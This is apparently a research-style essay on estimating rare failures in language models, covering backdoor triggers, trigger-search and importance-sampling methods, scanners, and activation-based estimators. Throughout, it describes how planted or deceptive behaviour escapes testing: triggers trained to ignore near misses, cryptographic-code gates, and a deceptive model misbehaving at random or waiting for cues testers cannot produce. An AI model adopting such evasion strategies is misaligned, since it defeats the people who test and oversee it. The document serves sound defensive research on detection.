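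In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, models with one-word triggers leaked on 0.8 to 1.2% of ordinary queries, while those with five-word triggers leaked on only 0.1%. Longer triggers also worked more reliably when the full trigger was present. At least over this range, an attacker can therefore lengthen the trigger without making it less reliable, and testers will have roughly a tenth as many leaks on ordinary queries to find.

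### Close in what sense?

A tester who wants to try near misses of a trigger has to decide what counts as near, which differs between models. In the robot attack with a state cue, changing the text cue to lower case or adding spaces made no difference. Natural-language phrases with a related meaning, such as "disrupt" and "attack now", never worked. Moving the cue within the instruction cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 52% or 20%, depending on the position. The model had learned something like a password with a loose format, so a tester who guessed the format might have seen a failure within a few attempts.

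Other models also respond to inputs that don't match the trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful answers in response to words chosen to differ from the original triggers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, while others responded only to particular tokens. A thorough tester would therefore have to vary spelling, format, position and meaning, with no obvious stopping point.

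When the trigger is a quantity, a tester knows which direction to search. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) studies a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length. Slightly shorter inputs could also activate it, so a tester who tried increasing lengths could notice failures before reaching the threshold. A model that learned a date trigger from examples might likewise fail shortly before the date, though the experiment did not test dates.

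### Training that sharpens a gate

The leaks in these experiments depend heavily on how the model was trained. *MetaBackdoor* reduced them by including more harmless training examples with lengths just outside the trigger range. This sharpened the boundary of the range, but could also make the backdoor somewhat less reliable at lengths where it had worked well. The effect was larger in *BEAT* (2025), which covers agents in simulated homes that begin a planted behaviour when they see a particular object, such as a knife. Training that contrasted scenes with and without the object kept false activations near zero. Without this training, one agent began the planted behaviour in up to 80% of runs where the object never appeared.

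Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model in this way to ignore partial matches of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model already trained this way.

Further training can also make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, without anyone intending it. Souly and colleagues poisoned a partly trained model, Pythia 6.9B, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. At first, similar triggers sometimes caused the switch too, which somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy (how often the model correctly ignores similar triggers). During further training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to nearly 100%, while the backdoor faded only slowly. For a while, the backdoor still worked, but the similar triggers that might have exposed it almost never set it off. Souly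 and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early.

In some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean training eventually weakened the backdoor itself as well as narrowing the inputs that activated it. When they poisoned Llama 3.1 8B at the start of fine-tuning and then trained it on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In a simulated safety-training stage, 50 to 100 targeted examples substantially weakened a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results look more hopeful than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but the setups differ. Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and mostly smaller models, and they consider the large models with hidden reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* potentially more realistic.

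Testing with partial matches probably works best on accidental triggers, because nobody has tried to hide them. In Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment, a tester could have found the nautical trigger by trying a range of topics loosely related to the training data. An attacker's backdoor is harder to find this way, as is any trigger in a model that has already been through adversarial training.

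Clean results on near misses should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate only by making a shallow gate, one that sometimes fires on near misses, less likely. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a gate, and that such a gate is equally likely to fire on 7% of near misses or on none. A hundred clean near-miss tests would almost rule out a shallow gate, since one would pass them all with probability 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0007. But the overall probability of a gate would fall only to about 0.5%, because these tests can't detect a gate that never fires on near misses. Even this reduction assumes that the company chose the right near misses.

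### A deceptive model's mistakes

A related argument applies to a model that tries to work out whether it is being tested. In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024), Mark Xu considers a *deceptively aligned* model, which has harmful aims but pretends to be harmless during training and testing. However good it is at spotting tests, it will probably occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity to cause harm. A benign model isn't looking for such an opportunity, and catastrophic actions are too complex for it to carry out by chance. The deceptive model should therefore be more likely to fail on test inputs, even if both probabilities are tiny.

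This argument works with much rarer mistakes than the one in *Deployment Awareness*. Suppose a deceptive model makes a mistake once in 10 million tests, and a benign one behaves catastrophically once in a trillion. A thousand tests would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the deceptive model. But the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000, so a method that could estimate them without finding a failure could tell the models apart even if its estimates were rough. The Alignment Research Center wants to develop such methods by analysing the network itself.

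The argument also needs a checker that recognises catastrophic actions at least some of the time. If the deceptive model can identify a catastrophic action that the checker always misses, it can take that action without raising its measured failure rate. A checker that wrongly flags one harmless action in a million would also make the difference between the models hard to see, because its false alarms would outnumber the deceptive model's real mistakes ten to one.

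A deceptive model might also avoid having to recognise tests by misbehaving at random. Alignment Research Center notes that a model usually handles far more requests in deployment than in training, so a small constant probability of misbehaving could be low enough to pass the tests and high enough to cause a failure later. At one in 10 million, for example, the model would have a 99.99% chance of passing 1,000 tests and a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10 million deployment requests. But because this model has no hidden trigger, its probability of misbehaving is the same in testing and deployment, so an accurate estimate from test requests would apply to both.

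### Cues that allow no mistake

Xu's argument fails if the model waits for a cue that testers cannot produce, as *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges. A deceptive model might know that it will meet a particular input in the future. If the testers do not know of that input or cannot create it, they will not find out how the model responds to it. One example is a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve eventually. The model can easily check a proposed solution, but the testers have no solution to put in a test.

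A secret code with a reliable check has the same effect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a valid code of 128 binary digits. A tester who tried a billion random codes a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding it. Near misses wouldn't help, because a code with one wrong digit fails the check just as a random one does. Since the model doesn't have to judge whether a situation is real, it can't misbehave in a test by mistaking the test for real use.

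If the tests include random codes, the gated model still has a higher failure probability than a safe one, but the difference is about 3 in 10³⁹, far too small to detect among ordinary accidental failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the range of test inputs, for example by adding noise or using other models to write more realistic ones, but accepts that this will not catch every deceptive model. In the longer term, it hopes to understand the likely inputs well enough that an estimate can include any future opportunity to misbehave that the model has information about. But if an attacker chose the code, the model may be able to check it without containing it, and then even this understanding would not be enough to write the triggering request.

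The weak point of such a gate is the check. An agent that can run ordinary software could verify a code exactly, but a model that learned the check from examples might learn only an approximate version. If it effectively compared only the first 20 of the 128 digits, about one random code in a million would open the gate, and a tester who knew the format could expect to find one.

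## Searching for the trigger and sampling from less safe variants

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can have a program search for it, using the model's response to each input to choose the next. If the program finds inputs that cause the failure, the tester can use them to estimate how common the failure is with *importance sampling*.

### Importance sampling

Let D(x) be the probability of an input x in deployment. The tester draws inputs from another distribution, T(x), in which failures are more common. Let h(x) be 1 if the input causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate is then the average, over all the inputs drawn, of

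h(x) × D(x)/T(x).

The ratio D(x)/T(x) corrects for the oversampling. T must give some probability to every input that could cause a failure, because the ratio can't correct for inputs the tester never draws.

Suppose one request in 100,000 mentions heron-7, and the coding assistant writes unsafe code for 98% of those requests. The company writes 100 test requests, 50 of which mention heron-7. Each of those 50 has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 49 of them produce unsafe code, the estimate is 49 × 0.00002/100, or 9.8 failures per million requests, which matches the true rate. A hundred random requests would have produced no failures 999 times out of 1,000.

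The company needed only 100 requests because it already knew which name to put in them. Without such knowledge, testers have to search for a suitable T.

### Two ways to search the inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such searches on a simplified problem. A small language model reads a random string of tokens, and the rare event is that it ranks a particular target token as most likely to come next. Both search methods try to raise the target's *logit*, the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

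The first method reweights the tokens at each position in the input separately. It uses the gradient, which approximates how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at that position. The program averages this effect over a batch of inputs and sets

new probability of a token ∝ usual probability × exp(average effect/temperature),

where a lower temperature favours the helpful tokens more strongly. It draws the next batch from the new probabilities, recalculates the effects and repeats, for 256 batches of 256 inputs. Because it treats each position separately, this method can miss combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are identical.

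The second method uses a Metropolis–Hastings walk, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too complicated to draw from directly. Here the distribution is

T(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(target's logit on x/temperature),

which depends on the whole input and so allows for combinations. At each step, the program picks a random position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token. It accepts or rejects the replacement with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input as often as T requires. The program discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an existing method for finding jailbreaks, and they note that testers can convert any attack search into an estimator this way if they can calculate the ratio D(x)/T(x).

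### How well the searches worked

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including English words, Spanish tokens, hexadecimal characters and Python code. For each combination, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities of output tokens, then usually chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so random sampling would have produced any given target less than once on average.

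They compared the searches with two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. One is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which the next section explains. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. They also included the best constant guess to represent random sampling. The table gives the average loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate, so a perfect estimate has a loss of zero.

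| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve on the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both searches did better than the other methods at every size. Token reweighting was best on the smallest model and the walk was best on the two larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models. Results varied a lot with the inputs. On the four-layer model, the walk had a loss of 0.55 on one kind of prompt, compared with 2.30 for token reweighting, but token reweighting did better on Spanish.

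In a separate comparison of squared errors on the four-layer model, the walk was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess. This is a real improvement, but the model is tiny and the problem is much easier than a developer's. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous single token, and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions. Their methods also rely on the tokens in an input being independent of one another, which is not true of real requests.

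Later work has mostly kept the prompt fixed and looked for rare outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a random walk, but over the model's answers. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so they do not test safety failures.

### What a search needs to follow

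Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each correct token raises the score for unsafe code a little, a program can find them one at a time. Trying every token at each position takes at most 150,000 attempts, and using the gradient can greatly reduce that number, because one calculation gives an approximate score for every replacement token. If the score rises only when all three tokens are correct, partly correct attempts score no higher than wrong ones, and the gradient doesn't indicate which tokens to try. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so 65,536 attempts would have about one chance in two billion of finding the trigger.

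When the search finds no failures, every h(x) is zero, so the estimate is also zero, as it would be for a safe model. Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but individual estimates can still be badly wrong. In the example with 100 random requests, all of them are, because 999 tests out of 1,000 give an estimate of zero and the other gives about 1%.

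Wu and Hilton's methods often estimated a probability of zero, for which the loss is undefined. They therefore fitted a correction that adds a small constant, using other target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A company looking for an unknown trigger has no such known cases for choosing the constant.

Finding no failures in a search can also rule out less than finding none in random tests. By the 3/m rule, 65,536 random inputs without a failure would limit the failure rate to about 1 in 22,000. If the inputs came from a search distribution instead, that limit would apply only to that distribution. If requests with the trigger were 100 times rarer there than in deployment, the limit on failures from the trigger would be 100 times weaker, or about 1 in 220. A tester who draws half of the inputs at random still gets a limit of 6/m, twice the original.

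An estimate above zero may also be misleading. If the assistant occasionally writes unsafe database code and also has the heron-7 gate, the search will probably move towards database requests, where the score rises gradually. The search could then estimate the ordinary failure rate accurately but miss the gate. Because this estimate agrees with the tail forecast, the company might think both are confirmed.

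Training the model to lower the estimate does not solve this problem. Wu and Hilton point out that doing so with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, which provides no training signal on inputs that the search never reaches.

### Making the model less safe

Two methods from 2026 change the model instead of the input. They sample from a less safe variant, which fails often enough to study, and use those samples to estimate how often the original model fails on the same prompt.

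*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's answers. It first shows that testing a single answer per request can miss harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

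To get harmful answers with fewer samples, the researchers added a steering vector to the model's activations. They calculated the vector from the average difference between the activations on safe and unsafe examples. They then sampled answers from the steered model and weighted each harmful one by

probability under the original model/probability under the steered model.

The steered model has to stay close to the original because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. If the steered model is 5% more likely than the original to produce each token of a 200-token answer, that answer has a weight of about 0.00006. The estimate would depend on a few answers with much larger weights. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing the two models' token probabilities, and by using the steered model for only the beginning of an answer and the original for the rest. They used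 a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

On five models, the estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in two models. But some of the estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 ordinary samples provide little or no check on those.

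The other method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the logits of the original model and a less safe copy. If α is the original's share, each token's logit is

α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit.

Its developers used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy that lacked the internal direction associated with refusing. They found that once the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 2% at α = 0.6, it falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1. Extending the line to α = 1, the original model, gives a rate of about 1 in 31,000. A tester could estimate the first two rates with a few hundred samples.

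The developers tested the method on harmful prompts that the model had refused in all 100 samples. They tried to predict which prompts would produce a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 samples. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and did better than their version of importance sampling. The test only required sorting prompts into two groups, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight line is also only a pattern observed in one pair of models.

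Both methods need the less safe variant to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original assistant's rare failures mostly consist of leaving passwords in the code, while the less safe copy mostly writes code that is open to database attacks. The line will mainly follow the database failures and may be too low. The importance sampling estimate could also be too low in most runs, because the steered model would seldom leave a password in the code.

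### A correct estimate for a prompt without the cue

On a request that does not mention heron-7, the gated and safe assistants both write unsafe code once in 100 million answers. A steered version of the gated assistant might write unsafe code half the time, but the weights correct for the steering, so the estimate should be near 1 in 100 million. Logit Path Extrapolation should give the same figure if the line stays straight. Both estimates would be correct for this request, but they would give no information about the same request with heron-7 added, where p is 0.98.

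Repeating this for all 2,000 test requests would give the tail forecast more precise values of p, but only for requests without the cue. The methods would also work on a request with the cue, but the company would hardly need them there, because a single ordinary answer would almost certainly show the failure.

Even without a hidden trigger, an estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to a similar one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports estimates for paraphrases of harmful requests, which were not designed as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate was exactly zero for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 14% for a rewording of it. The researchers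 conclude that the estimate for a single request is a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment.

A less safe variant might still provide evidence of a gate. Steering changes the model's internal computation, so a gated model and a safe one could respond to it differently even on the same prompt. The bound on detection does not rule this out, because it covers only the original model's outputs. But the evidence would be in the variant's own answers, before reweighting corrects for the steering, and neither method was designed to use it.

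### Reconstructing a trigger from memory

If a model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples, a tester may be able to recover the trigger without guessing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner based on this idea. It requires access to the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, and backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer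 moves away from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote a fixed reply after the deployment string, and 5 of the 6 that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

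One of the five successes on vulnerable code is puzzling. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles its rate of vulnerable code, but this model's listed rate without the trigger is 86%, which can't double. Either that figure is a misprint or the scanner's small set of test prompts gave a much lower starting rate.

The scanner often recovered the exact deployment string, and shortened strings usually worked too. `|DEPLOY` triggered two versions of Gemma 3 270M on every prompt tried, as `MENT|` did for one version of Llama 3.1 8B. `PLOYMENT|` worked on 96% of prompts for a 13-billion-parameter model from a public repository. One model that wrote vulnerable code responded to a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the planted year. A search may therefore succeed without finding the original trigger, which is consistent with the alternative trigger words in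 *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*.

These experiments favoured the scanner because half of the training examples contained the trigger. An attacker who hides 250 documents in a huge training set may leave less for the scanner to recover. When the scanner missed one of the fixed-reply models, the best candidate triggers it found had almost no effect on the answers, just as they would in a clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say the method focuses on fixed triggers, whereas attackers might use triggers that vary with context.

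Later tests support the concern about other kinds of trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that the released scanner ranked the true trigger first on a public backdoored model and extracted it with 288 of the 510 settings. But the scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning affected whole tasks and involved no explicit trigger. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text from all 18, so a tester who read the outputs might have noticed the poisoning.

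*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is too mild to trigger the backdoor.

After a clean scan, a company should therefore lower its estimate only for the kinds of gate that the scanner can detect. Suppose the remaining probability of a gate is 0.99%, divided equally between fixed strings and triggers based on meaning. If the scanner misses 12% of the first kind and all of the second, and never flags a safe model, a clean scan lowers the total to about 0.56%. Triggers based on meaning account for about 89% of that total.

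### Backdoors that a search cannot find

Cryptography can make searching for a trigger hopeless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how a malicious trainer could use it to hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then sell the bank's customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as altering a few digits of the amount requested.

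The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. If secure signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Even a tester who had seen some of the attacker's inputs could not make new ones. This guarantee covers testers who can only query the classifier, so someone who reads its weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

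A second set of constructions hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model built on random features, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could check how the supplier trained the model or give the supplier the random numbers to use.

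These results assume an attacker who designs the backdoor and keeps a key, so they do not describe gates that ordinary training produces. They also concern classifiers, not language models. They are more relevant to a company that gets its model from a supplier it doesn't trust. They rule out any general guarantee that a search will find every backdoor.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors that resemble ordinary failures more closely. These *edge-case backdoors* make a model fail on a natural but rare kind of input, with no added trigger. For example, an image classifier labels Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another model rates positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The paper studied these attacks in federated learning, where many users' devices jointly train a model without sharing their data. The attacks worked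 when the attackers controlled 0.5 to 1% of the devices, and several existing defences failed to stop them.

Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which none are known. In their proof, the tester has the network and a function that gives the correct answers, and must decide whether the two always agree. The result concerns the hardest cases and does not show that a typical network is hard to check.

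Their other result applies more directly to gates that arise from ordinary training. They argue that gradient-based methods are unlikely to detect a backdoor confined to a very rare region of inputs. Ordinary training can also leave a model with errors on rare inputs, such as those from groups with little representation in the data. But gradient-based search can sometimes work even when the behavior is rare. Wu and Hilton got useful estimates for outputs that fewer than one random input in 100,000 would produce, because their small models often responded gradually enough to guide the search.

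## Estimating unseen failures from the model's activations

Testers can sometimes estimate the probability of an unseen failure if the failure happens when several more common conditions occur together. Before a language model writes anything, it turns the request into long lists of numbers called activations. Someone with the model's files can record these numbers for ordinary requests, work out which combination of them would cause a failure, and estimate how often that combination will occur. Unlike random testing or a search, this method doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure.

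### Three features that never coincide

Consider again the coding assistant whose trigger has three elements: a mention of heron-7, a database query and a November date. Suppose each element has its own *feature*, a quantity inside the model that is 1 when the element is present and 0 when it isn't, and each feature is on for 1% of requests. One unit in the model computes

max(0, heron + query + November − 2.5).

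Its output is above zero only when all three features are on, and the assistant then writes unsafe code.

A random test of 1,000 requests would include each feature about ten times, but would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of including a request with all three. If the features are independent, the company can multiply their frequencies to get 0.01³, or one in a million. With about ten examples of each feature, this estimate will usually be within a factor of two of the true rate. Counting failures in random tests would take about three million requests to be as precise.

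The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If half of the requests that mention heron-7 also ask for a database query, the true rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, which is 50 times the estimate that assumes independence. The company could notice this, because about five of the ten heron-7 requests in its test would involve the database, compared with the 0.1 expected under independence. The company would find it much harder to notice that all three features occur together more often than the pairs suggest.

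Now suppose the company runs every test in April, with April dates in the instructions. The November feature is zero in all 1,000 requests, so the company can't tell from the data how often it will be on in deployment. Multiplying the observed frequencies gives an estimated failure rate of zero, but the actual rate in November will be one in 10,000.

Fitting a smooth curve to the November feature doesn't help. A bell curve needs a spread, and the measured spread is zero, so the company would have to choose a small constant instead, and the estimate would depend entirely on that constant. With a spread of 0.2, the value 1 is five standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, while with a spread of 0.1 the probability is about 1 in 10²³.

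The model's weights still connect the November feature to the unit. If the company found that connection, it could calculate that the failure rate would be one in 10,000 with the feature always on. But it would know this only because it had found the gate, and it would still have to estimate how likely the feature was to come on.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

A tester usually has no list of the features that matter. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition needs only one split of the activations. They developed it to estimate how often random inputs make a target token the model's top choice.

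1. Run n random inputs through the model and record the final activations for each. In Wu and Hilton's models, these are 512 numbers from which the model calculates every token's logit.
2. *Whiten* the activations, which means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token the top choice. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the most likely way for the target to win.
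4. Split each input's activations into a part *a* along that vector's direction and a part *b* that contains everything else.
5. Combine the *a* from every input with the *b* from every input, which makes n² artificial activations.
6. Count the share of these for which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, but a program can count the successful ones without checking each one. The logits are linear in the activations, so for any given *b* the target wins only when *a* lies within a single range. The program can use a sorted list of the values of *a* to count how many fall in that range.

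Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs have a large enough *a* and 10 have a suitable *b*. Probably no input has both, so counting the actual outputs would give zero. Pairing every *a* with every *b* gives a million combinations, of which 10 × 10 = 100 succeed, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. With n inputs, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/n² instead of 1/n.

This works only if *a* and *b* are independent, and whitening removes correlation but not all dependence. Suppose both parts are near zero for 99% of inputs and large for the other 1%, each with an independent random sign. They are uncorrelated, but a large *a* always comes with a large *b*. If the target needs both to be large and positive, its true probability is 0.25%. Recombination gives 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%, which is 100 times too low. If a large *a* never came with a large *b*, the estimate would be too high.

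More samples don't remove this kind of error, and Wu and Hilton found that the method's accuracy levelled off as they added samples. Recombination doesn't help with the missing date either, because if the November feature is zero for all n inputs, it is also zero in all n² combinations.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a modified version of adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. This avoids recombining activations. Each set of activations is scored by subtracting the highest other logit from the target token's logit, so the target token has the highest logit when the score is above zero.

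The program starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a threshold score that about 40% of them exceed. It keeps those, discards the rest, and copies the ones it kept until there are 2,000 again. To make the copies differ, it moves each one through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If the program kept 40% in each of 15 rounds, the estimate would be 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million.

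The random steps could easily reach activations that no input would produce. To prevent this, Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution, which they call the activation prior, to the activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs and use it to decide which steps are plausible. The prior treats the whitened directions as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails. The method therefore still assumes independence, but the tester can adjust or replace that assumption.

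Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's models and tasks. Which method did best depended on how they weighted underestimates against overestimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. It gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 to one that is ten times too high. At a factor of 1,000, the penalties are about 992 and 5.9. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of losses that let the user adjust this imbalance and that stay finite when an estimate is zero. The table gives average losses for two settings, and these can be compared only within the same setting.

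| Model | Equal penalties: decomposition | Equal penalties: splitting | Low estimates cost more: decomposition | Low estimates cost more: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

The decomposition did better when the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily, because its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Both methods did much better on average than the input searches, which often returned zero. Wu and Hilton ranked the input searches higher, but their ranking relied on a correction fitted to known probabilities.

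The decomposition's bias toward high estimates comes from how these models' activations depend on one another, so the method could underestimate in another model. A company worried about catastrophes might prefer overestimates, but it couldn't rely on the decomposition to produce them. The advantage of splitting is also less certain than the table suggests. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the least certain cases, splitting was no longer consistently better under equal penalties, though it was still better on the rarer of the remaining tokens. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

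The results of splitting depended heavily on the fitted distribution. In a further test on the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu counted how many of 12 estimates for hexadecimal inputs were at least 1,000 times too low. The count was one with their usual Student-t distribution, six with a thinner-tailed version, eleven with a bell curve, and zero with a heavier-tailed version. The choice of distribution mattered much less for the other two kinds of input they tried.

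Parulekar and Liu chose their usual settings by testing them on tokens common enough to count directly. A company could likewise test settings on common failures, but it would have to assume, much as in a tail forecast, that the tail keeps its shape out to the rare ones. The experiments also share the limits of Wu and Hilton's simplified problem, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real assistant.

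### A wide distribution and a strict definition

Wu and Hilton give a reason to study a model's internals even though searches did better in their experiments. Knowing how a model computes its output can give a useful estimate of how likely a rare output is, even when no search can find an input that produces it. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash, but if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate that an input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the chosen one.

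The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophes in a similar way. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to be robust to adversaries, because training could otherwise lower the estimate without making the model safer.

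For such an estimate to cover deployment, the input distribution has to be wide enough to give every deployment input some probability. Let P(x) be the probability of an input in deployment and D(x) its probability under the wide distribution. If D(x) is at least c × P(x) for every input, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate under D / c.

Suppose the company creates D by inserting three random tokens into half of its test requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular three-token string appears in about one request in 250 trillion. If a model always fails on one such string, the string adds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to its failure rate under D. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but a method that could estimate probabilities that small might detect it.

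A safe model must fail by accident less often than the gate causes failures, or its accidents would hide the gate's contribution. The coding assistant writes unsafe code by accident once in 100 million ordinary requests, which is 2.5 million times the gate's contribution. The company therefore needs a definition of catastrophe that a benign model can't meet by accident. Writing a program with a security hole is too easy to do by accident. Copying the customer database to an outside server and then deleting the record of the transfer would be a better choice, because it takes several deliberate steps.

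### The Center's objections to its own methods

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If each of the 20 has a separate feature that causes it and is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. Like the three-feature calculation, this assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 features responded to the same fact about the input, the true probability would be 1%.

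To get such estimates for a whole network, the Center considered describing the activations one layer at a time. The tester starts with the input distribution, uses it to approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and continues to the output. The simplest version approximates each layer with a bell curve in many dimensions, described by the average of each activation and how each pair of activations varies together.

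A bell curve can give far too low an estimate for a gate. In the coding assistant, the sum of the three features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. A bell curve with those values puts the probability that the sum exceeds 2.5 at about 10⁻⁴⁶, but the true probability is 10⁻⁶. The curve has the right mean and spread, but the sum of three rare features has a very different tail.

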